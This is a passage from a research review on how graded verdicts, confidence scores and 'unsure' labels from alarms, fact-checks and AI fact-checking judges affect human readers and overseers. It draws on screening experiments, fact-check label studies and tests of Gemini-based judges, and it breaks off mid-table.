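The threshold appeared to matter much more. The second experiment used a lower threshold, so the binary alert produced four false alarms for every miss instead of one. The pilots' sensitivity was 3.38, compared with 1.89 in the first experiment. The two experiments used different pilots, though, and Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain. A lower threshold helped here and a higher one helped in Berlin, but the findings are compatible because the better binary alarm was correct about 70% of the time in both cases, often enough for people to take it seriously.

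*Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) tested a middle level that worked as an abstention. Students, 23 per group, looked for an abnormal cell among five shapes, either alone or with one of four aids. All the aids had a d′ of 2. The binary aid always answered and was right 84% of the time. The other three answered "normal" or "abnormal" only when the evidence was strong enough.

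| Aid | Cases answered | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100% | 84% |
| Narrow middle level | 82% | 90% |
| Medium middle level | 64% | 94% |
| Wide middle level | 47% | 96% |

Students did better with an aid than without one. Those with a middle level did slightly better than those with the binary aid, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and neither were the differences between the three widths. With groups of this size, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Also, when the aid was unsure and abstained, the screen showed only "Waiting for sample…", which participants may not have read as a sign of a hard case.

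How an aid expresses its confidence may matter little. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019), people judged whether an image had more blue or orange dots, helped by an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid gave a binary answer along with its confidence, as a number, a rating or words. Participants did similarly with every format, and well below what they could have achieved by optimally combining the aid's judgement with their own.

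Where the confidence appears may matter more. *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that likelihood cues work best when the display merges them with the information people are judging, and that binary cues are more effective when the two have to be shown separately.

### Baggage screening at three levels of reliability

*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) reports the most recent of these experiments, and one of the smallest. The analysis covers 18 graduate students who searched X-ray images of bags for knives, guns and other forbidden items. A simulated detection system advised them and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each level. Every student saw 100 images with a binary alarm and 100 with a four-level one, and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item. The table shows the system's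 messages at 80% reliability.

| Alarm | Message | Images out of 100 | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-level | Danger | 22 | 77% |
| Four-level | Warning | 16 | 44% |
| Four-level | Possible safe | 20 | 20% |
| Four-level | Safe | 42 | 5% |
| Binary | Danger | 38 | 63% |
| Binary | Safe | 62 | 10% |

The binary alarm merges the four-level alarm's "Danger" and "Warning" into a single "Danger", and its "Possible safe" and "Safe" into a single "Safe". This hides the difference between images that are 77% and 44% likely to contain a forbidden item, and between those that are 20% and 5% likely. A screener with limited time would benefit from looking most closely at the "Warning" and "Possible safe" images.

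The students did not clearly benefit from this information, and neither format was better overall. The differences at 70% and 80% reliability were not statistically significant. At 90%, students did better with the binary alarm. With four levels, their average d′ was 1.87, below the system's own 2.56. They could have matched the system by treating the top two messages as "danger" and the bottom two as "safe", so a lack of information can't explain the result. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion when the system was almost always right. At that reliability, only 16 of 100 images received one of the two middle messages, so students also had little to gain from them.

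This result comes from six people, and one or two who misunderstood the messages could have produced much of it. Zhou recommends four levels for less reliable systems and two for more reliable ones. Only the recommendation of two levels is supported by a significant performance difference. The recommendation of four rests mainly on interviews and on trust ratings at 70% reliability, and those ratings also did not differ significantly between formats.

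The advice also conflicts with the pattern in human forecasting and in the training of language models, where better judges supported finer grades. The two are compatible if a better judge has more to convey but its overseer needs it less, though six students are too few to establish that.

### From alarms to claims

Alarm levels express how likely a danger is rather than its degree. For example, a bag either contains a gun or does not. The closest equivalents for an AI judge are "probably false", "false, 70% confident" and abstention, so these experiments do not apply to "half true" verdicts that mean part of a claim is wrong.

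Operators in the experiments also had unusually good chances to learn what each level meant. In Berlin, participants practised on 100 containers, heard a sound after each mistake and then learned how often each light had been right. The detector behaved the same way throughout. An editor using an AI judge would probably find it harder to develop a separate response to each grade, because the editor may check a few dozen claims a day, seldom finds out which verdicts were wrong, and may be using a judge whose error rates change with the topic or the latest update.

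Telling people how reliable each signal is can replace some of that experience, but some figures help more than others. Du and colleagues had 60 participants look for threats in drone images with help from an imperfect detector. Some participants were told how often the detector was right when it raised an alert and when it didn't, or how often it was right overall. They used it more appropriately and scored higher than those who were told what share of threats it caught and what share of harmless cases it cleared. Those last two figures are less useful because people have to combine them with how common threats are, as in the luggage example. For an AI judge, "70% of claims with this grade were true" would therefore be more helpful than "this judge catches 90% of false claims".

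The findings on threshold placement apply most directly to AI judges, since any judge that reports "true" or "false" has a threshold, even if nobody chose it. If overseers ignore a judge's "false" verdicts because too many are wrong, its designer could add a "probably false" grade or reserve "false" for stronger cases. An experiment that compares graded verdicts only with a badly placed binary one cannot show which remedy works better. Most of the alarm studies have this weakness. The one that included a stricter binary alarm found that this alarm worked best, but its participants could not check anything. Overseers who have time to check some of the claims would lose the middle grades that help them choose which ones to check.

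## How readers respond to partial and "unsure" fact-checks

The alarm experiments did not cover verdicts such as "half true", but researchers who study fact-checking have put such labels in front of thousands of readers. Their experiments make three comparisons that are easy to confuse:

- a fact-check with a rating scale against one without
- a middle verdict, such as "half false", against an extreme one, such as "entirely false"
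- a decided verdict against an undecided one, such as "unsure"

None of these studies varies granularity alone, because readers who see "half false" instead of "entirely false" receive a different verdict rather than the same verdict on a finer scale.

The readers in these experiments also differ from overseers. Most are members of the public with no training in checking claims, and many of the claims concern politicians they already like or dislike. Nobody holds them responsible for errors they let through, and they get no feedback on how often each label is right. An editor who would have to publish a correction has more reason to read beyond the label and more chance to learn how reliable it is. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people first interpret a label than of how a practised overseer would use it.

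### Fact-checks with and without a rating

*Correcting political and consumer misperceptions* (Amazeen, Thorson and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a rating scale adds anything to a written correction. Participants in the online experiment saw a misleading claim from either a politician or an official of a breakfast cereal company. Some then read a correction, with or without a scale that marked the claim as false. The American Press Institute's *New research on political fact checking* reports the average belief scores, with lower scores meaning less belief in the claim.

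| Who made the claim | No fact-check | Text only | Text and rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal company official | 39.21 | 32.78 | 30.88 |
| Politician | 42.08 | 39.73 | 40.25 |

For the cereal claim, the text lowered belief by 6.4 points, and the scale lowered it by another 1.9. For the political claim, the text lowered belief by 2.4 points, and the scale had no additional effect.

The Institute for Public Relations, which summarises the study, suggests that people with no stake in a claim often rely on quick cues, such as a picture of a meter. It suggests that the picture matters less to people who care about the claim because they are more motivated to work through the explanation. When the politician belonged to the opposing party, readers already thought the claim was false before they saw the correction, so it told them little new. Corrections of a politician from the reader's own party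 worked with or without a scale.

Readers preferred fact-checks that had a scale. Amazeen and colleagues found no partisan backlash against the correction or its publisher, though some journalists had feared that ratings would cause one.

Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, reached a less favourable conclusion about scales. They combined 30 experimental results covering 20,963 participants. On average, fact-checks improved the accuracy of political beliefs by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. The effect was weaker when the fact-check used a truth scale, refuted only part of a claim, or concerned a campaign statement.

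The two findings partly agree. Walter and colleagues looked only at political misinformation, and Amazeen and colleagues also found no benefit from a scale for political claims. The findings still differ on whether a scale does nothing for political claims or does harm. Amazeen and colleagues' experiment has the better design for answering that question because they randomly assigned who saw the scale, whereas Walter and colleagues' meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many other ways. Studies with truth scales may also have been more likely to involve campaign statements or partly true claims, and 30 results are too few to separate these influences with much confidence.

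Where the marker points on the scale could matter too. Amazeen and colleagues' scale always pointed to "false", but a scale can also point to "half true". A fact-check of a half-true claim should change beliefs less than a fact-check of a false one, so a smaller effect would not mean the fact-check had failed.

### Middle verdicts and blunt ones

In a 2019 experiment in Hong Kong, reported in *An experimental study of the effectiveness of fact checks* (Tsang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), 511 people saw the same false news article and then a correction. The correction gave no verdict, "half false" or "entirely false", and its evidence was either numerical or narrative. Among people whose attitudes conflicted with the article, "half false" led to a more positive view of the issue than "entirely false" did. This group also showed some signs of a backfire effect, in which a correction moves people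 in the opposite direction from the one intended. The researchers suggest that a less certain verdict can reduce this effect.

But "half false" expresses a degree of truth rather than uncertainty. The finding also concerns people's views of the issue, which doesn't tell us how accurate their beliefs were. If the article was wholly false, "half false" understated the problem, and a milder reaction to that verdict doesn't show that readers were better informed. The sample was also small, with about 85 people for each of the six combinations of three verdicts and two kinds of evidence, before dividing them by their attitudes.

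For about a year from December 2016, Facebook added "Disputed" tags to stories that fact-checkers had debunked. *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment, run in May 2017, that compared this wording with "Rated false" among 2,994 Americans. Apart from a control group that saw no headlines, each participant saw three true headlines and six false ones, half of them favourable to Donald Trump and half hostile. In the groups with tags, four of the six false headlines had a tag naming Snopes and PolitiFact as its source. Participants rated each headline from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

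| Tag on the false headline | Average rating | Share who thought it somewhat or very accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 29% |
| "Disputed" | 1.73 | 19% |
| "Rated false" | 1.62 | 16% |

"Disputed" had about three quarters of the effect of "Rated false", and the difference was statistically significant. Neither tag measurably changed how willing people said they were to share the headlines. Politics made little difference, except that "Rated false" reduced belief in anti-Trump headlines most among people who disapproved of Trump, who had the most reason to want them to be true.

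"Disputed" is more a vague label than a middle grade of truth. It could mean that fact-checkers reject the story, that people disagree about it, or, as Clayton and colleagues suggest, that Facebook is reluctant to take a side. The experiment therefore compares a vague label with a clear one. Every tagged headline was also false, so the blunter tag was always the better one. It would not always be better for a judge that makes mistakes.

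A rough calculation shows when a milder label could help such a judge. Suppose the judge flags 100 headlines, of which 90 are false and 10 are true. It is certain about 50, all false, and doubtful about the other 50, which include the 10 true ones. Suppose also that each tag lowers belief in true headlines as much as Clayton and colleagues found for false ones (13 percentage points for "Rated false" and 10 for "Disputed").

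| Labels used | False headlines a reader stops believing | True headlines a reader stops believing |
|---|---|---|
| "Rated false" on all 100 | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| "Disputed" on all 100 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| "Rated false" on the certain 50, "Disputed" on the rest | 10.5 | 1.0 |

Using "Disputed" everywhere reduces the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, so readers get no better at telling true from false. Using both labels does as little harm as "Disputed" alone and corrects more false beliefs. This gain comes from using the weaker label where the judge is less reliable, so it depends on the judge identifying which of its verdicts are doubtful.

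Labels can also affect how readers judge unlabeled claims. If some false headlines have a tag, readers may assume that someone has checked the rest and found them accurate, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Clayton and colleagues found no statistically significant effect, but their study was too small to detect one of the size that Pennycook and Rand had reported in 2017. They estimated that ratings of untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 and 0.04 points, close to Pennycook and Rand's 0.03. An overseer may likewise take the absence of a flag as approval if an AI judge flags only the claims it rates as doubtful.

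Clayton and colleagues also tested a general warning about misleading articles, shown before any headlines. On the four-point scale, it lowered the ratings of false headlines by 0.08 and those of true headlines by 0.12. Because the warning didn't identify which stories were wrong, it made people more sceptical overall but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Softening the language of a correction may make even less difference than changing the label. In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, a survey experiment with 2,228 participants, Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021) corrected people who had said they would share a false story. They hedged some corrections and gave a longer explanation in some. They found minimal evidence that hedging or a longer explanation affected whether people replied or accepted the correction.

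Much of this research uses claims that are clearly true or clearly false, but *True, false, or in between?* points out that real news is often neither. In its three studies, 4,046 people judged 72 political statements from across PolitiFact's scale. An experiment on middle verdicts needs such statements, because "half false" is the wrong label for a claim that is entirely false, and it can have an advantage over a blunt verdict only when the claim is partly right.

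### Reactions to "lack of evidence"

Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, avoided wholly false claims by choosing ten rumours that Snopes had classed as unproven. They asked 11,145 young American adults to rate a rumour from −2 (definitely false) to 2 (definitely true), showed them an invented verdict or none, and asked them to rate the rumour again. Besides "Mostly True" and "Mostly False", there were three undecided verdicts, each with a small chart:

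- "Mixed Evidence": fact-checkers' decisions covered the whole range from true to false.
- "Divided Evidence": fact-checkers were split between definitely true and definitely false.
- "Lack of Evidence": there was too little information to decide.

After "Mixed Evidence" or "Divided Evidence", the average rating was about the same as with no verdict. After "Lack of Evidence", it was 0.21 points lower, close to the average for "Mostly False".

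Park and colleagues attribute this to an aversion to uncertainty. Some readers may also have reasoned, as AVeriTeC's annotators sometimes did, that if the claim were true, there would be evidence of it. Either way, readers did not treat the label as neutral. An overseer who reacted the same way might delete a claim that needed another search.

The direction of an error may matter too. "Mostly False" lowered ratings by 0.82 points compared with no verdict among people who at first believed a rumour, while "Mostly True" raised them by 0.59 among those who at first doubted it. Park and colleagues infer that a fact-checker's mistake may be harder to undo when it labels a true claim false than when it labels a false claim true.

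They also conclude that fact-checks make people's views less extreme whatever the verdict. This conclusion is less convincing because ratings moved towards the middle even when people saw no verdict. Someone who starts at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards, so some of this movement would happen without a fact-check.

### When a language model is unsure

The main experiment on "unsure" verdicts from an AI, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), used a model that is long out of date. In March 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web, whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. The model answered in ordinary sentences, which three of the researchers sorted into "true", "unsure" and "false".

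| Model's answer | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The study had 2,159 American participants. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw the model's answers, and some could click to reveal them. Another group, added in 2024, saw fact-checks written by a person.

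The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Among people who always saw the model's answers, it was 4.5 percentage points lower than among those who saw only headlines, a difference that was not statistically significant. But two kinds of answer did significant harm:

- When the model wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.75 points.
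- When the model was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.12 points.

The first result is over-reliance in the strict sense, since readers did worse with the wrong verdict than others did without it. In the second, readers also did worse than they would have alone, though the model had not given a wrong verdict. Together, these results account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. Four of the 20 true headlines fell by 12.75 points, which lowers the average for true headlines by 2.55. Two of the 20 false headlines rose by 9.12 points, which raises the average for false headlines by 0.91.

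The 18 correct "false" verdicts did not make up for this, apparently because readers mainly needed help recognising true stories, and the model was usually unsure about those. Readers given human-written fact-checks scored 18 points higher on discernment than those who saw only headlines, nearly all because they believed more of the true headlines. Their belief in false headlines hardly changed.

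The comparison does not show that people trust humans more than AI. The human-written fact-checks were always right, opened by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false, and commented on the publisher's reputation. Participants were not told that a person had written them, and the researchers collected the data at least a year later.

People who could choose whether to see the model's answers did not benefit either. About half opened nearly all of them and the other half opened few. When the model had correctly labeled a headline false, participants who opened its answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who did not. The answers probably did not cause this difference. People may have opened the answers for headlines they already believed and then ignored the verdict.

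The 9-point rise for "unsure" is uncertain because it comes from only two headlines, and it runs in the opposite direction to Park and colleagues' result for "Lack of Evidence". The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT often began by calling the event possible and then added that it had no information about it, which a sceptical reader could take as mild support. "Lack of Evidence" suggests that someone looked and found nothing. If so, a judge's designer cannot assume that all abstentions affect readers in the same way.

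Of the 15 headlines this model marked "unsure", 13 were true. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts every "unsure" as an error and so puts the model's accuracy at 52%. Counting "unsure" as "true" would raise it to 85% (34 out of 40), while counting it as "false" would give 58% (23 out of 40). An overseer who knew the model's record could therefore have treated "unsure" as a sign that a headline was probably true, but readers who saw one headline after another without feedback had no way to learn this.

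However, this pattern might not hold for recent false stories, where "unsure" could have meant something quite different. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the model recognised false headlines more easily because they were older and more likely to be in its training data.

Current systems that search the web have less reason to abstain on recent news. Grok abstained in only 2.1% of the answers that Wack and Warren studied, compared with 15 of 40 for ChatGPT 3.5. The closest to an updated test is *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), in which participants could ask a live chatbot with web search as many questions as they liked. This time, the AI helped people tell true headlines from false ones. The paper suggests three reasons for the different result: the chatbot was set up for fact-checking and could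 search, all the headlines were less than six months old, and people could ask follow-up questions instead of reading a screenshot.

Wrong verdicts still changed people's beliefs, as they had in 2023. Better models give fewer wrong verdicts, but they do not help readers resist them. We do not yet know whether an "unsure" from a current model would still make false claims more believable.

### Colour scales and evidence meters

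Some designers show how factual each part of a text is instead of giving one verdict for the whole. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) compared three such displays in a study of 104 employees of a large technology company. Participants all saw the same AI answer about Beyoncé's films, with a Wikipedia paragraph below it that they were told to treat as accurate. The researchers had written the answer so that about half of it was wrong, and each part had a factuality score between 0 and 1.

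One display coloured every part on a scale from red to green, another highlighted only the parts that scored below 0.5, and a third printed the scores as numbers. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of granularity better than any of the label experiments, because both use the same scores, but the second shows only whether each score is below 0.5. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their trust in the system that wrote the answer and how easy it was to judge the answer's accuracy. The table shows their ratings for displays with a score for each phrase and for displays with a score for each word.

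| Display | Trust (phrases) | Trust (words) | Ease (phrases) | Ease (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 2.63 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Full colour scale | 3.31 | 3.62 | 4.74 | 4.72 |
| Highlights below 0.5 | 3.22 | 3.49 | 4.53 | 4.88 |
| Numbers | 3.21 | 3.54 | 4.38 | 4.32 |

All the displays raised trust, but they did not differ significantly from one another in trust or ease. People ranked the full colour scale first, by a small margin. So the study gives designers no strong reason to prefer the full scale to the threshold.

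The rise in trust is hard to interpret. Everyone saw the unmarked answer first, so some of the change could come from seeing the example again or from hearing about the new feature. The colours also did not make the answer any more accurate. The 87 people who had rated its accuracy at 4 or below trusted the system more after seeing the scores, perhaps because the scores confirmed their doubts, while the 17 who had thought it accurate trusted the system less. Do and colleagues see this as people adjusting their trust appropriately, but they did not test whether anyone found more errors. Trust can also rise without the task getting easier. When they added numbered references to the source instead of scores, trust rose to 3.40 but ease fell to 3.81.

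Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, measured whether people could tell true text from false. Their 81 participants each read three short texts, about silk, matcha and quantum computing, and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One text had no label, one had a banner labeling it as made by AI, and one had a panel showing how many of its claims were verified, such as "5 / 5".

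| Display | False texts | True texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

This result does not show that a graded display works better than a binary one, because the two did not report on the same thing. The banner showed who wrote the text, not whether it was true, and it appeared on true and false texts alike, so readers could not use it to tell them apart. The difference of 1.66 must therefore have another source, such as closer reading or the texts themselves. For example, the false text with a banner was always about quantum computing, while the true ones were about silk and matcha. The false text with an evidence panel was always about matcha.

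The panel was also always right, because the researchers set its scores by hand, giving every true text a high score and every false one the lowest score. No participant saw a middle value, so the panel was in effect a perfect binary verdict with some supporting detail. A fairer test would include some wrong verdicts and compare the panel with an equally accurate plain "true" or "false". Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe their result as an upper limit on what the panel could achieve.

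The working version of their score is far from perfect. It splits a text into claims, searches the web for each one, and adds up the support:

score = (1 − inconsistency) × tanh(total support ÷ 5)

Inconsistency is how often five answers to the same question contradict one another, and tanh is a function that levels off at 1. Total support gives more weight to reputable and relevant sources, and a claim with one ideal source adds 1 to it. The formula does not divide by the number of claims, so the score depends on the total support for a text rather than the share of its claims that are supported. If the answers are consistent, a text with five claims, each with one ideal source, scores tanh(1), or 0.76. A text with 20 claims, only ten of which have such a source, scores tanh(2), or 0.96.

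Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested the score on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another model had judged to be false. The score did little better than guessing (an AUC of 0.535, where 0.5 is guessing), partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions. Readers who trusted this score as much as the participants trusted the perfect one would often feel surer of an answer for no good reason.

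## Google DeepMind's tests of verdicts and confidence shown to raters

The label experiments mostly tested ordinary readers, but Jain and colleagues tested people doing an overseer's job. Their paid raters decided whether single sentences written by Gemini were accurate, with or without help from an AI judge. These experiments are the closest to human oversight of an AI judge, but they varied which parts of the judge's work raters saw, not how many grades its verdict had.

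The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Jain and colleagues give the example of a sentence, from an answer about green lakes, that says phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three specially trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the right answer. The participants in the experiments came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and had no particular skill in fact-checking.

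### Confidence from repeated sampling

The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. Its verdict on a sentence could vary between runs, and Jain and colleagues used this variation to measure its confidence. They ran the judge 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict among these as final.

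confidence = verdicts that match the most common one ÷ all valid verdicts

If 20 of 33 runs return "accurate" and 13 return "inaccurate", the verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence. With two possible verdicts, confidence can't fall below 50%. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, since the judge's accuracy rose roughly in line with them.

Repeated sampling turns many binary verdicts into one graded score. "Accurate, 61% confident" and "inaccurate, 61% confident" become 61 and 39 on a scale of how likely the sentence is to be accurate. But the method measures only how consistent the judge is, so a judge that misreads the same web page in every run will be wrong with 100% confidence. The score is also imprecise, because with 33 runs and a confidence near 62%, the typical sampling error is about 8 percentage points. A new set of runs could easily put the same sentence at 54%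 or 70%.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 20 times on each question and compared two measures of confidence. One was the agreement between the 20 answers, and the other was the average confidence the model stated. After recalibration, the stated confidence had the better Brier score.

### Letting confidence decide who judges

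In the first experiment, 475 people rated the sentences without help. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The judge was right 87.7% of the time, so an overseer who replaced its verdicts with the majority vote would have lowered accuracy.

Jain and colleagues instead used the judge's confidence to choose who judged each sentence. The AI's verdict stood if its confidence was above 0.62, and people judged the rest. The reported percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of errors.

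| Judge's confidence | Sentences | Judge's errors | Majority vote's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 125 | 292 |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 111 | 80 |
| All | 1,918 | 236 | 372 |

Routing leaves 205 errors, 125 from the judge (top row) and 80 from people (second row). Its accuracy is 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the judge alone, a statistically significant difference. The graded signal helped here even though raters never saw it and so could not misread it. The system used it to decide which cases needed human attention, which is the main advantage claimed for finer verdicts.

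The gain might be slightly smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on these sentences. Routing also offers little protection when the judge is confidently wrong. The 280 sentences sent to people made up 15% of the total and contained 47% of the judge's errors, but no person looked at the other 125 errors, because the judge was highly confident in them.

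Its value also varies between tasks. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people checked statements based on Wikipedia with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which gave each statement a probability of being true. GPT-4o alone was right 73.3% of the time. Routing some statements to people raised this to 74.9% when they saw the AI's probability and 74.7% when they did not. That difference was not significant, so the gain came almost entirely from choosing whether a person or GPT-4o would decide.

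Routing adds less accuracy when the AI is better. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, routing would raise accuracy only from 86.4% to 86.7%, and people would decide 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%. The estimate assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, since the researchers ran no new experiment with Sol.

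Xu and colleagues found almost no benefit from routing some questions to human raters, across eight sets of questions on knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. Their best routing rule raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more right answers out of 952, and the study was far too small to detect a difference of that size. The AI was wrong and the majority of raters was right on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify them. On the three deception tests, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Routing helps only if the confidence signal finds likely errors and people can do better than the AI on those cases.

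### Ten displays of the same judge's work

Jain and colleagues next tested what to show the people who received the doubtful sentences. They divided raters into ten separate groups with an average of 72 people each. One group worked without help, and the other nine saw different selections from the judge's output:

- **Search results:** the judge's queries, with links and short extracts
- **Evidence:** the quotations that the judge had selected from those results
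- **Reasoning:** the factual claims in the sentence, with an explanation of how the evidence bore on each
- **Verdict:** "accurate" or "inaccurate"
- **Confidence:** a word and a rounded percentage, such as "low (65%)"

Every version warned raters that the material could be misleading. The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the judge's confidence was 0.62 or below. The judge was right on about 169 of them and wrong on 111.

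| What raters saw | Accuracy, all 280 | Where the judge was right | Where the judge was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the judge | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The caption of one chart in the paper gives 69.3% for unaided raters, but 67.3% appears in the detailed results and fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row.)

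Evidence without a verdict was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. It helped raters when the judge was right and did no detectable harm when the judge was wrong. Search results without the selected quotations made little difference, with accuracy at 68.7%. Accuracy was lowest, at 64.9%, when raters saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict, though this was not significantly worse than no help.

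Raters who also saw the judge's reasoning and verdict did best where the judge was right, but they over-relied on it and did far worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Compared with unaided raters, they gained the equivalent of about 25 right answers where the judge was right and lost about 18 where it was wrong, a small net gain that was not statistically significant. An overseer whose job is to catch the judge's errors would have done better without the verdict.

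Even a careful overseer who gives weight to a judge that is usually right will sometimes accept its mistakes. But on these sentences the judge was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than the unaided raters, so raters had good reason to keep their own view when they disagreed with it.

In a further test, Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on sentences the judge got wrong from about 61% to 67%. Raters who saw the judge's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters with the same bonus.

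### Was confidence the harmful part?

Showing raters a verdict with confidence, but without evidence or reasoning, also made them significantly worse where the judge was wrong. Showing the verdict alone did not make them significantly worse, but the two results are too close to conclude that confidence caused the harm.

In the researchers' statistical model, the verdict with confidence cut the odds of a right answer on those sentences by about 30%. Several other displays, including the verdict alone, cut the odds by 16% to 29%, and the strongest of these effects narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). The experiment could reliably detect only falls of about 12 percentage points or more, so a verdict alone could have done considerable harm without producing a significant result. The researchers do not report a direct comparison of the two displays,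 which they would need to show that adding confidence makes a verdict more harmful.

Showing confidence could also do little to help raters in this test. They saw only sentences with a confidence of 0.75 or below, and the 280 sentences in the main results all fell between 0.50 and 0.62. Confidence is most useful for telling doubtful verdicts from safe ones, and routing had already removed the safe ones. Raters could still have seen from the figures that every verdict was uncertain, but they followed too many of the wrong verdicts.

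Xu and colleagues tested a display that showed the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's main answer was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, because people did no worse with the AI's help than without it, but the display did little to help them catch the AI's mistakes.

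### When raters had more practice

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with the evidence display to take a majority vote. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people decided the 280 doubtful sentences this way, compared with 89.3% when unaided raters decided them. But the unaided ratings came from the first experiment, and the new one was open to everyone who had taken part before, so some of the two-point gain may have come from practice.

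A later experiment supports that suspicion. It used the same pool of raters, who had since done more fact-checking for this team and others, with an average of 471 people in each of four groups. Unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. The table shows how each group did on the 280 doubtful sentences and how accurate the whole system was when that group's majority votes decided them.

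| What raters saw | Effect on individual accuracy, doubtful sentences | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the judge | 74.1% (baseline) | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | No significant change | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | No significant change | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Fell to 70.0% | 88.9% |

Showing raters evidence no longer clearly helped, and the fullest display now lowered their overall accuracy on the doubtful sentences. In the earlier experiment, the same display had helped enough when the judge was right to offset the harm when it was wrong. As raters improve, a judge that is right about 60% of the time can help them less and has more chances to mislead them.

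Practice is a plausible explanation for the improvement, but the experiment did not isolate its effect. Jain and colleagues compared waves of raters rather than following the same individuals, and people could take part in more than one of the four groups. The results show that a display chosen for one set of overseers may stop working when the overseers change, even if the judge stays the same.

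This time, accuracy on the doubtful sentences fell significantly only with the display that included confidence. The drop with evidence, reasoning and a verdict narrowly missed significance. The final accuracies of 88.9% and 89.3% differ by about eight sentences out of 1,918, which is too small a difference to attribute to the confidence figure.

### What the collapsed labels leave out

These experiments provide little evidence about degrees of truth. The judge could have called a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", but on this set its overall verdict was always "accurate" or "inaccurate", perhaps because of its training. A sentence counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate, so a sentence whose only error was a date got the same label as one that was completely made up.

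Raters had more options, and could answer "accurate", "inaccurate", "unsupported", "disputed" or "doesn't require attribution", or say that they couldn't confidently assess the sentence. Before scoring the answers, the researchers converted everything except "accurate" and the opt-out to "inaccurate". A rater who chose "unsupported" because they found no source for a false sentence therefore got the same credit as one who found the error. If the sentence was true but hard to verify, "unsupported" counted as a mistake.

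The researchers also scored every "can't confidently assess" as wrong. This treats an overseer who asks for a second opinion the same as one who approves a false sentence, though it is reasonable for measuring how many usable answers a system produces. Raters also stated their confidence on a four-point scale. The analysis did not use these ratings, which could show whether seeing a verdict made people more confident in their mistakes.

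Confidence always appeared as a word and a percentage together, so the experiments cannot show whether raters responded to "low", to "65%" or to both. No condition varied granularity alone.

### Experiments that change only the number of levels

In the second stage of their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues had about 2,000 people each judge eight statements with each of several kinds of AI help. One kind showed the AI's full probability that the statement was true. Another grouped these probabilities into three ranges and showed the average for the statement's range (24%, 57% or 81%). A third showed only the share of all statements that were true, about 65%.

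| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
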